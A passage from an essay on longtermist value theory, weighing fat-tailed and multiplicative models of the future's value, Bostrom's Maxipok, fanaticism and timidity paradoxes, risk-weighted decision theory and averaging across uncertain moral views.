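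The survey's wording was also ambiguous. Gómez-Emilsson admits that it didn't specify whether participants should compare minutes or months, and falling in love can last for months. A month of happiness might seem ten times as good as a day of it without being any more intense. Most participants also gave a higher ratio than their own scores implied. For example, someone might score two experiences at 10 and 8, which implies a ratio of 1.25, but say that the first was twice as intense. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect that people give similar scores to experiences of very different intensity near the top of the scale, but people may also exaggerate when asked for a multiple.

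Some evidence points the other way. The perceived intensity of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of physical intensity, a pattern known as the Weber–Fechner law, and Forethought cites signs that pleasant feelings follow it too. If so, doubling the cause of a pleasure would add only a fixed amount to the pleasure. Gómez-Emilsson replies that the law may reflect our inability to tell intense experiences apart, even if they differ greatly. The law could also hold within each kind of experience but not between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding a baby is far better than eating ice cream.

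Forethought also suggests a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best possible experience followed by nearly ten years of neutral experience. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so preferring the ten years implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best human ones. Many people would choose the ten years, though this may be because they can't imagine the best possible experience.

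We can't easily extrapolate from any of this to minds that don't exist yet. We didn't evolve to be happy. An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce within minutes, but it can't gain nearly as much in the same time, which may be why agony comes more easily than ecstasy. Other minds might have joys at least as intense as our worst pains. This is a good reason to think that minds could be better off than human experience suggests, but a fat tail also requires the best minds to be much better off than the other minds that future people are likely to create. That gap may be enormous if most future minds do jobs for people who never considered their happiness. But if most designers can easily make minds that are as happy as possible, ordinary uses of resources will improve along with the best ones. We can't determine which is more likely from a survey about births and bereavements.

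The uncertainty is even greater if things other than pleasure have value. If value comes from getting what you want, we would have to compare the strength of desires in very different minds. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, we would have to judge whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. Forethought seems right to remain agnostic about Extremity of the Best.

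### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill's other explanation works even if no use of resources is spectacularly good. Their toy model has five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the product of all five. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average product is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. The 75th percentile is 0.034, so even a future better than three quarters of the others is worth very little. The 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. The best tenth of futures contribute just over half of the expected value.

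If a future's value is the product of several factors, one very low factor is enough to remove almost all of the value. Forethought gives the example of a future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. Raising the 0.94 to 1 would add about 0.001 to the product, while raising the 0.03 to 0.9 would bring it to about 0.64.

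The model multiplies factors together, so an extreme future is very valuable if it scores high on every factor, but not if it scores high on only one. If there are two factors and both equal t, value is t squared, which is convex, so raising both from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03, while raising both from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. With five factors, the same improvements add 0.0003 and 0.26. But when two factors share a fixed budget, an even split is still best, and spending everything on one yields nothing. A universe of ecstatic copies that scores 1 for happiness and 0 for diversity therefore has no value.

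#### Do the factors multiply, and are they independent?

The results depend heavily on both assumptions. In the table, each of the five factors is still equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The third column shows the value of a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile, and the last column shows the chance of a mostly-great future.

| How the factors combine | Average value | Best feasible future | Chance of a mostly-great future |
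|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, all five always equal | 0.17 | almost 1 | 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |

If the factors multiply and are independent, the view is fussy. If we average them instead, most futures are mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill defend treating value as a product of factors with two examples. Wealth is roughly lognormal, as we would expect if it were the product of many contributing factors. And someone whose life is going well in every respect except for severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to the median person than to those with the best lives. The second example shows that a single problem can do great damage, but if value is a product, any factor at zero destroys all of it. This is easy to believe about consciousness, since a universe without any may contain nothing that matters, but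 much harder to believe about diversity, since a million identical happy lives seem better than no lives at all. If value were happiness times (0.5 + 0.5 × diversity), a complete lack of diversity would only halve the value.

Multiplication also gives the wrong answer when a factor can be negative. If people in some future are miserable and we score their happiness at −1, reducing their autonomy from 1 to 0.1 raises the future's value from −1 to −0.1. But taking freedom away from miserable people doesn't improve their world. The model makes sense only for futures in which every factor is at least neutral.

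Another difficulty is how to interpret a diversity score of 0.5. Diversity has no natural unit, so the obvious reading is that the future is worth half as much as it would be with ideal diversity and everything else unchanged. If diversity is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, then half of all futures lose more than half their value because they have too little of it. That is a bold claim, and the model assumes the equivalent for each of its five factors. If each factor were instead equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.8 and 1, the average future would be worth 0.59 and the worst 0.33.

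Independence is doubtful as well. *A copula-based model for multivariate ordinal panel data* (2016), a statistical study of wellbeing, reports that satisfaction in different areas of people's lives tends to rise and fall together. It also mentions the view that people can't be fully happy without a basic level of satisfaction in each important area, which would make happiness more like a product than an average. Societies may be similar, since one that is wise and well governed is likely to get many things right. But some goods conflict. With two factors, the average product is 0.33 if they are always equal, 0.25 if they are independent, and 0.17 if every gain in one is an equal loss in the other. So the model's average could be too low or too high, depending on whether the main obstacle is a general lack of wisdom or a conflict between goods.

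### Dichotomy and the Maxipok rule

If most futures are worth little compared with the best, one response is to treat the future as all-or-nothing and concentrate on avoiding the worst. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb along these lines, called Maxipok, under which people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

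Forethought's counterexample is a choice about world government. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate the risk, but it would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, which would reduce the value of the future by 5% at every later time. Maxipok recommends the government. To see what this leaves out, let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people avoid it, and count catastrophe as 0. If b is the status quo and x is the action, the action changes expected value by

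(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The first term comes from the change in the risk of catastrophe, and the second from the change in how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. With K_b set at 1, the world government adds 0.01 through the first term and subtracts 0.05 through the second, so it makes things worse by 0.04.

Maxipok would be safe if the second term were always tiny. Forethought formulates a thesis, Dichotomy, that would make it tiny, given some modest further assumptions. According to Dichotomy, nearly all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one with almost no value and one with very high value, and nothing we do can move a future outside them. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

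#### How binary is the value of the future?

Two probability distributions for the value of the future can have the same average but differ in how binary they are. Suppose the average is half of the maximum. If every level of value is equally likely, 80% of futures have between a tenth and nine tenths of the maximum. Beta distributions, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, can keep the same average while putting more probability near the two ends. With both parameters at 0.1, only 19% of futures fall in that middle range, and with both at 0.01, about 2% do. In the last case, almost the only way to improve the future is to make a good outcome more likely.

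One argument that value is close to binary is that a civilisation across the reachable universe could be many orders of magnitude larger than ours, so on an ordinary scale nearly every smaller future would be close to zero. But Dichotomy also requires a cluster near the maximum. Suppose value is spread over 27 orders of magnitude, each equally likely. About 96% of futures then have less than a tenth of the maximum, yet there is no cluster near the top, and half of the expected value comes from futures with less than half of the maximum. The product of five factors is distributed similarly, with many futures near zero and progressively fewer at higher values. Value can therefore be concentrated in a few futures that still differ greatly in value, and improving one of them can matter as much as avoiding a catastrophe.

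#### Three arguments for Dichotomy

Dichotomy is therefore plausible only if there is some reason for futures to gather near the top. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best path over time, much as a planet's gravity captures objects that come close enough. On this view, a society that achieves even 1% of the possible value will end up with 90%. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator could shape society in countless ways. It adds that he might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it in case it changed his mind.

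A low ceiling on value could also create an upper cluster, since most surviving civilisations would get close to it. The ceiling would have to be low enough for this but high enough that we aren't near it already, or protecting the future would gain us little. It also wouldn't make bad futures close in value. Forethought imagines a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain, and a technology that would either prevent this by ending civilisation painlessly or make the hell ten times as large. It seems reasonable to use the technology only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%, which means treating the larger hell as ten times as bad. If badness grows without limit in this way, terrible futures differ greatly in value, and making one less terrible could be extremely important.

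The remaining argument is that, given Extremity of the Best, future people will produce either the single most efficient good or something with less than a thousandth of its value. But they might produce both. Suppose the best use of a star is worth 1,000 and every other use is worth 1. If people who want the best use control 30% of the stars, the future achieves about 30% of the possible value, and if they control 60%, about 60%. The same is true if each person splits their wealth between the best use and themselves. So a fat tail makes the division of resources more important, and the total can fall anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum. I find this the most damaging objection to Dichotomy, because it holds even if the tail is as fat as anyone has claimed.

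Forethought adds that someone who gives some credence to both Dichotomy and a smoother spread should expect a mixture of the two, which isn't dichotomous. One could reply that the best futures are far better if Dichotomy is true, so this possibility should count for more. But the same reasoning would favour a view on which the best uses are 100,000 times better than the others, and then one on which they are ten billion times better, with no obvious place to stop.

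#### What is left of Maxipok

Someone could defend Maxipok without Dichotomy by arguing that only a catastrophe has permanent effects. The effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values might all fade over millions of years. Forethought points out that this would support a narrower rule, maximising the chance that civilisation survives, because on this view no dictatorship could be permanent. It also doubts that everything else fades. Artificial general intelligence could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping exact copies of itself, and the first groups to settle distant stars might be able to defend them forever.

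Without Dichotomy, Maxipok may still be a good guide when an action greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe and barely affects anything else. But on views that place most value in a few futures, it is hard to say which outcomes count as OK. On a linear view, common-sense utopia achieves almost none of the possible value because it never leaves the solar system. This looks like a permanent and drastic loss of potential, and so an existential catastrophe. If we count it as one, maximising the chance of an OK outcome comes close to aiming for one of the best futures. If we instead count common-sense utopia as OK, Maxipok gives us no reason to prefer a future 10²² times as valuable.

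## When to gamble or specialise and when to take the middle option

If a few extreme futures hold most of the possible value, it may seem obvious that people should aim for one of them, even if they have to give up a good future that they could have had for certain. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. An extreme outcome is so good that the middle option is worth less than a fraction p of it.
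2. People can take a gamble that has at least a probability p of producing the extreme outcome, and otherwise produces nothing worse than extinction, which has value 0.
3. One option is better than another if it has a higher expected value.
4. People should choose the better option.

Therefore, people should take the gamble.

The conclusion follows, because the gamble is worth at least p times the value of the extreme outcome and the middle option is worth less than that. Convex value supports premise 1. If value is the square of the share of resources that goes to some good, even a 26% chance of the full share is better than a guaranteed half. But premise 1 can also be true if value is linear, since the middle option may be one small society and the extreme outcome a vast one. Specialising is the case in which p equals 1, so it involves no chance and doesn't need premise 3.

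Someone who puts a ceiling on value rejects premise 1, at least for large enough prizes. Someone who fears outcomes worse than extinction rejects premise 2. Risk-averse decision theories conflict with premise 3, as do rules that ignore tiny probabilities. Premise 3 also gives no answer if the expected value doesn't exist, which can happen when a distribution has very heavy tails. Premise 4 is false on moral views that sometimes forbid the better option. If we measure value by gambles against extinction, as Moorhouse and MacAskill do, premise 3 is true by definition, and most of the disagreement is then about premise 1.

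### Specialising when options have fat tails

*Fat tails* can favour specialists even when every option is certain. *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, an online post, illustrates this with wild animal welfare projects that vary in popularity and effectiveness. It generates random options with two scores each, drawn from either normal distributions (bell curves) or lognormal ones, and examines the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative is better on both scores.

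When both scores were normally distributed, the frontier bulged outwards and included good all-rounders. When both were lognormal, it caved inwards, and the options near the middle did poorly on both scores. With one score of each kind, it was close to a straight line. If the scores are normal, the post recommends compromises such as sterilising stray dogs. If they are lognormal, it recommends an option that is outstanding in one respect, such as a book of poetic short stories about the harsh lives of wild animals. Mathematicians call the bulging set of options convex, which is confusing because that set favours the middle, whereas a convex value function favours the extremes.

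The difference comes from geometry. If two independent scores follow the same bell curve, centred on zero, then an option at any given distance from the centre is equally likely to lie in any direction, so the best options lie roughly on a circle. Among 3,000 options, we should expect about one to be at least 4 standard deviations from the centre. A specialist at that distance scores 4 and 0, while an all-rounder scores about 2.8 on both. To get lognormal scores, we raise the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each normal score, which stretches high scores far more than middling ones.

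| Scores | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, added together | 4 + 0 = 4 | 2.8 + 2.8 = 5.7 |
| Lognormal, added together | 54.6 + 1 = 55.6 | 16.9 + 16.9 = 33.8 |
| Lognormal, multiplied together | 54.6 × 1 = 54.6 | 16.9 × 16.9 = 286 |

The last row shows how much depends on how the two qualities combine. If popularity determines how many people adopt a project and effectiveness determines how much good each of them does, the total good is the product of the two, and the all-rounder is about five times as good as the specialist, despite the fat tails. The post assumes we can't convert popularity into effectiveness, but a commenter objected that drawing both on one chart already implies a rate of exchange. If we plot the logarithms of the scores instead, the same lognormal options form a round cloud with a bulging frontier. So we can't tell from the shape of the frontier alone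 whether to specialise.

The result also depends on the two scores being independent. If their logarithms have a correlation of 0.5, the sums are nearly equal, at 62 for the specialist and 64 for the all-rounder. The tails also have to be fat enough. If the logarithms vary only a quarter as much, the all-rounder's sum is higher, at 4.1 compared with 3.7, even though both scores are still lognormal. Another comment on the post points out that other people may already have taken the projects that do well on both counts. The remaining options would then favour specialising even if the original ones didn't.

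Specialising can involve more than one good. The post suggests picking several options, each outstanding in a different way. A future civilisation could likewise devote some star systems to happiness and others to art. This works if the value of the two goods adds up across the civilisation, but not if each society needs both to have much value.

### Giving up common-sense utopia for a small chance of something better

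*how hard to achieve is eutopia*, an online summary of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, describes a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a 10% chance of something far better. It measures value relative to extinction in a few hundred years, so anyone who thinks common-sense utopia is more than a tenth as good as the alternative should reject the gamble. On a linear view of value, even a chance of 2 in 10²² would be worth taking, because common-sense utopia uses so little of the resources within reach.

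Such small probabilities may matter in practice. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) modelled how our influence on the future fades over time. In one model humanity settles space and civilisation's potential value grows with the cube of time, and in the other humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. He found a robust case for trying to improve the far future if we simply maximise expected value, but on some plausible empirical assumptions this case depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

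A fanatic will give up any good outcome for any chance, however small, of a large enough prize. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, extends fanaticism to disasters, so that any bad outcome is less bad than some tiny chance of an extreme disaster. Accepting one long shot doesn't make someone a fanatic, since she might refuse a longer one, but it is hard to say where she should stop.

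### A chain of 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are about to die and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving you ten years. You accept, and he makes another offer. Each new ticket is for ten times as many years, but your chance of getting them is 99.9% of what it was with the previous ticket.

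| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | 1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 in 10²² |

Each trade looks worth making because it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. But after 50,000 trades, you have given up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

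Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how good gambles are must have one of three unattractive features. Some theories are fanatical, or "reckless" in the paper's terms, which means that they rank any chance of a large enough prize, however tiny, above a smaller prize that is certain. Others are timid, which means that at some point a tiny drop in the probability of winning outweighs any increase in the prize. The rest violate transitivity, so a series of improvements can end with a gamble no better than the first. If a theory isn't timid, some larger prize always makes up for a slight drop in probability, and a finite number of slight drops can take the probability from certainty to any level above zero. If betterness is also transitive, the last gamble must be better than the first, which makes the theory fanatical.

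Choosing a stopping point doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose you decide to stop when your chance reaches 50%. If no prize could persuade you to accept a chance of 49.95%, you are timid at that point. Otherwise, a more generous devil can keep you trading.

If you abandon transitivity, you can say that each trade improves your position even though the whole series makes it worse. But if you think the last ticket is worse than the first, you should be willing to pay a small fee to swap back. You would then hold the first ticket again, minus the fee, and have the same reasons to repeat the trades.

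#### The cost of fanaticism

The St Petersburg game is a problem for fanatics. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 years of happy life if this happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Every possible prize is finite, but the expected number of years is infinite. Someone who maximises expected years would therefore be disappointed by whatever she won, and would give it up to play again. Beckstead and Thomas argue that even fanatical theories that don't use expected values conflict with plausible dominance principles in cases like this. Fanatics also have to prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite good. Their decisions could then depend on guesses about the probability of infinite goods, as in Pascal's wager.

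#### The cost of timidity

Timidity seems less modest when we look at smaller stakes. Suppose a machine will save 1,000 lives if a golden ticket comes up in a raffle, which has a 10% chance of happening. A timid person might hold that a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives is no better than this. Now the machine is upgraded to save 10,000 lives, but it has a 1% failure rate and saves only 999 when it fails. This is surely an improvement. After the next upgrade, it normally saves 100,000 lives, and 998 if it fails. After 1,000 upgrades, it normally saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody if it fails, so the overall chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives is 9.9%. If every upgrade is an improvement, the timid judgement is wrong. To keep that judgement, a timid person has to say that some upgrade makes things worse, because one more life lost in a rare failure matters more than multiplying the enormous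 number saved otherwise by ten.

The other problem Beckstead and Thomas raise is about distant places. Suppose a galaxy we can't affect may contain n good lives, and we have to choose between two plans for our own galaxy.

| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the distant galaxy | n | 0 | 0 |
| Lives added by the first plan | 0 | n | 0 |
| Lives added by the second plan | N | 0 | 0 |

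Let N be a trillion times n, and let p be more than a trillion times q. The second plan then has over a trillion times the chance of creating a trillion times as many lives. But for some such numbers, a timid view doesn't rank the second plan higher. If value has a ceiling, for example, the n distant lives may bring the universe so close to it that the N extra lives add almost nothing. The first plan adds lives in the one case where they would still make much difference to value. We could avoid this by applying the ceiling to humanity's own contribution, but the view would then violate stochastic dominance.

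### Where a ceiling on value stops the trades

Under expected value theory, a view is timid if and only if it puts a ceiling on the value of finite prizes. A ceiling ends the devil's game quickly. If x years of happy life are worth x/(1 + x), you should stop after three trades, with a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years. If the ceiling is so distant that it takes 10²² years to get halfway there, you should stop after 25 trades, with a 97.5% chance of 10²⁵ years. Because the prizes grow so fast, the distance to the ceiling hardly affects your chance of survival. In both cases you would turn down any further prize, however large, if it reduced your chances by another 0.1%.

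Diminishing returns without a ceiling aren't enough to justify refusing the trades. If value is the square root of the number of years, each trade still multiplies expected value by about 3.2, so maximising expected value means taking all 50,000.

A ceiling on the value of goods also doesn't settle how to treat bads. A reversed version of the devil's game offers ever longer periods of suffering with ever lower probability, and avoiding fanaticism there requires a floor on value. Beckstead and Thomas find a floor even harder to accept than a ceiling, because extra years of misery don't seem to become less bad as they add up.

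#### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very unlikely outcomes as if they had no chance of happening. But which outcomes count as very unlikely depends on how finely we describe them. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each of which may be unlikely enough to ignore even if the chance of living those ten years is one half. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better rule, on which people ignore the best and worst ends of the distribution except to break ties. They think even this rule leads to an especially extreme form of timidity.

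The threshold also has to be surprisingly high. If you ignore only chances below one in a million, you can still make about 13,800 trades with the devil, which would leave you almost certain to die that night. To stop while you still had a 90% chance of surviving, you would have to ignore chances far too large to ignore in ordinary life.

### Risk-weighted decision theory

Buchak's risk-weighted theory is inconsistent with premise 3 because it gives less weight to benefits that arrive only in the luckier cases. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak argues that expected utility theory leaves out part of practical reasoning. People have to decide how much they want each outcome and how likely it is, but also how far to risk something worse for the chance of something better.

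One of her examples is a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences, because if u is utility, the first implies that 0.1u($5m) + 0.01u($0) is greater than 0.11u($1m), and the second implies the reverse.

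Buchak's theory can accommodate both preferences. Suppose the weight on a probability p is p squared, and that winning nothing has value 0, $1 million has value 1 and $5 million has value 2. The first gamble is then worth 0.02 and the alternative about 0.012. In the second choice, the certain million is worth 1 and the gamble about 0.99. The fact that people have these preferences doesn't show that the preferences are rational.

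Risk-weighting matters most to the choice about common-sense utopia when the probabilities are moderate. Someone who values common-sense utopia at 0.45 and squares probabilities needs about a 67% chance of a best feasible future to give it up, instead of 45%. On a linear view, squaring raises the required chance from about 10⁻²² to 10⁻¹¹, but people should still take gambles that are almost certain to fail.

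Buchak's theory alone doesn't prevent fanaticism, as Beckstead and Thomas point out. A chance p of a prize with utility u is worth r(p) × u, where r is the risk function. However small r(p) is, a large enough prize makes up for it unless utility has a ceiling. If r squares the probability, each trade of the devil's tickets multiplies your ticket's value by 9.98 instead of 9.99, so you still take all 50,000 trades.

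Risk-averse people can also end up worse off over a series of choices. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, describes a birdwatcher called Sheila who values every new species equally. On Wednesday she can either see 49 new species for certain or visit a reserve where she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has. On Thursday she can either see another 49 for certain or visit a reserve where she will see 100 if the migration has started and none if it hasn't. She thinks each possibility is equally likely. If she takes the safe option both times, she sees 98 species, but if she takes both risks, she is certain to see 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows about both choices in advance, she will plan for them together and take both risks. People deciding the future of humanity may have no second gamble that would make up for the first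 one failing.

### Could a risk-averse person favour extinction?

The argument for gambling assumes that no outcome is worse than extinction. Pettigrew drops this assumption and adds risk aversion. He considers two imaginary charities, the Happy Future Fund, which tries to secure a long and happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation, which tries to bring about a painless end to humanity. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily good human life. The last two columns show how a donation changes each probability, in ten-billionths.

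| Future | Value | Probability now | Happy Future Fund | Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | nearly 99.9% | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

The Happy Future Fund makes the miserable future slightly more likely because it may secure a long future without making that future happy. Even so, donating to it raises expected value by about 2 billion units, while donating to the Quiet End Foundation lowers expected value by about 2,000.

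With a risk function r(p) = pⁿ, Pettigrew finds that the order reverses if n is greater than 1.5. At n = 1.5, a small increase in the chance of the best outcome counts for only about a thousandth as much as an equal increase in the chance of the worst one, so the Fund's three extra chances of bliss are worth far less than its one extra chance of misery. With these numbers, the order in fact reverses at about n = 1.08. Someone with that value of n would prefer a guaranteed 48 birds to a coin flip for 100, which hardly seems too cautious.

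Pettigrew also argues that the conclusion may apply to people who aren't risk-averse. He imagines the leader of eight roped climbers who has to decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous section. Three of them would want to turn back and five would want to go on. He thinks she should turn back, because people whose choices could harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious of those others. Since many of the people our choices affect will be cautious, he thinks everyone may have to choose as a risk-averse person would.

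He doesn't claim this is a definitive case for extinction, and he recognises that many readers will take it to refute the assumptions. One of these is that a happy future is only as good as a miserable one is bad. He considers the reply that art, science and other achievements make the happy future better, while nothing comparable makes the miserable one worse. With n = 1.5, these achievements would have to make the happy future roughly 600 times as good as the miserable one is bad before the Fund came out ahead of the Foundation.

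A better reply is that the list of charities is too short. Suppose a third charity reduced the chance of a miserable future by two units, as the Quiet End Foundation does, but raised the chance of a happy future by two units instead of lowering it. A risk-averse donor should prefer it to both of the others. So Pettigrew's numbers give cautious people a strong reason to prevent terrible futures, but a reason to favour extinction only if they have no other way to prevent them.

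### When expected value doesn't exist

Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, raises a more basic problem for premise 3. The value of the future may have such heavy tails that it has no expected value. In the Pasadena game, for example, the possible gains and losses, weighted by their probabilities, are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in that order, they sum to about 0.69, but rearranged they can sum to any number.

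Wilkinson thinks the real future may be similar. He imagines that civilisation spreads into clusters so far apart that the expansion of the universe eventually cuts them off from one another. In each period, every cluster has some chance of dying out and at least as high a chance of founding a new one. Value is proportional to the total number of years that all the clusters last, and for simplicity the average year is equally likely to be good or bad. He approximates the result with a distribution that he calls the Aquila game, in which the probability density of value v is

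p(v) = a / (b + |v|^(3/2)),

where a and b are positive constants. Far out in the tail, a future at least 100 times as good is only a tenth as likely, so the larger futures contribute more and more to the average. The good half of the distribution has an infinite average and the bad half a negative infinite one, and their sum is undefined.

Wilkinson points out that the limited number of stars within reach doesn't rule this out, because we can't be certain of the relevant physics and our descendants might be able to create new universes. Any positive probability of the Aquila game is enough to leave the whole future without an expected value. We then can't use Premise 3 to compare the options in any real choice, even to conclude that two breakfast cereals with exactly the same effects on the future are equally good.

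His proposed repair is to rank each option's outcomes from worst to best, cut off equal slices of probability at the two ends, and average the rest. He then looks at what happens to the average as the slices shrink towards nothing. If v(P) is the value a fraction P of the way along the ranking, the option's "invariant value" is

the limit, as ε approaches 0, of ∫ v(P) dP from ε to 1 − ε.

Invariant value equals ordinary expected value whenever that exists. The Aquila game is symmetrical, so its good and bad outcomes cancel and its invariant value is 0. To compare more complicated options, Wilkinson applies the same method to the difference between them at each point in the ranking. With this version, reducing extinction risk is an improvement if good futures are more likely than equally bad ones.

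Wilkinson discusses two objections. The first is that the extended theory violates independence, as Buchak's theory does. The second is that cutting equal slices from both ends may seem arbitrary, since uneven slices could give a different answer. He replies that equal slices are the only ones that always give a symmetrical gamble a value equal to its midpoint.

The repair leaves gambling for extremes as attractive as before. If good futures are likelier than equally bad ones, even the slightest increase in the chance of a long future is better than any finite benefit to people alive today. Wilkinson accepts that this is surprising and suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has the same result. Risk aversion can make expected utility well defined if it is strong enough for large gains and people are correspondingly risk-seeking about large losses. For example, the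 Aquila game has a well-defined expected utility if utility is the cube root of value. A ceiling and a floor on value would also guarantee that the expected value exists, but adopting them means accepting timidity.

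## Choosing when the right value function is unknown

Whether people should give up a good future for a chance of a much better one depends on the shape of the value function, and nobody knows for certain which shape is right. A person might give some credence to both a linear view and a bounded one.

She could simply act on the view she thinks most likely. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, object that if the most likely view has only a 10% chance of being right, this rule may lead her to choose an option she is 90% sure is much worse. It also gives her no reason to find out what the other views imply. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue that when she can compare the views, she should average their valuations of each option, weighting each view by its probability. Averaging accounts for how much is at stake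 on each view, but it requires a common unit of value.

### A safe option and a gamble

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who divides her credence equally between three utilitarian views. One puts no limit on value, one limits both how good and how bad an outcome can be, and one limits only how good it can be.

| Future | No limits | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
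| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The 0.0001 stands for any tiny positive number. If we average the numbers as they are, common-sense utopia is worth (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53.

Suppose she has two options. The safe one has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill's list of the options gives dystopia no value of its own. If we treat it as the worst feasible future, and eutopia as a best feasible one, the options compare like this:

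| View | Safe option | Upside option |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.05 + 0.72 = 0.77 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Ceiling only | 0.05 + 0.72 = 0.77 | 0.7 − 1,000 = −999.3 |
| Average | 0.53 | −332.7 |

The safe option has a much higher average value than the upside option, which falls far below extinction. Nearly all of the difference comes from the −10,000. If dystopia were worth −3 on the view with only a ceiling, the upside option would have a slightly higher average than the safe one.

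### Why the average needs a common scale

Each view determines its numbers only up to a choice of zero and unit. We could multiply every number in one column by a million without changing how that view ranks any gamble, but that column would then dominate the average. By setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 in every column, we assume that the gap between them matters equally on all three views.

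Greaves and Ord give a simpler example. Population A has 4 people with an average wellbeing of 50, and population B has 16 people with an average of 25. B has more total wellbeing (400 compared with 200) but a lower average. Someone who thinks totals and averages are equally likely to be what matters might calculate that B is better by ½ × 200 − ½ × 25 = 87.5. But if she counts each unit of average wellbeing as ten units of total wellbeing, B is worse by 25. Neither view determines which exchange rate to use.

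Some philosophers conclude that no such rate exists, so averaging is impossible. MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord believe instead that many moral theories share a universal scale, as Baker (2024) explains in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*. A universal scale would make comparisons meaningful, but we would still need a way to find out where each view belongs on it.

### Making fixed gaps equal

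We could equalise the gap between the worst feasible future and extinction, instead of the gap between extinction and the best feasible future. We would then divide the numbers in the ceiling-only column by 10,000 and leave the other two columns unchanged. Or we could equalise the whole range from worst to best by dividing the ceiling-only column by 10,001 and the other two by 2.

| Gap that counts as 1 on every view | Safe option | Upside option |
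|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −332.7 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Worst to best (range) | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The rows use different units, so we can compare numbers only within a row. Equalising the gap between extinction and the best future favours the safe option, but the other two methods favour the upside option because they shrink the −10,000 to about −1.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject all three methods because the methods depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we might affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, this makes the best feasible future over a billion times better. If we keep the value of the best feasible future at 1, the value of one happy solar system falls to less than a billionth of what it was on the linear view, while it barely changes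 on a view with a low ceiling. Someone deciding what to do with one solar system would therefore have to give the linear view less than a billionth of its earlier weight, just because astronomers had found more galaxies elsewhere.

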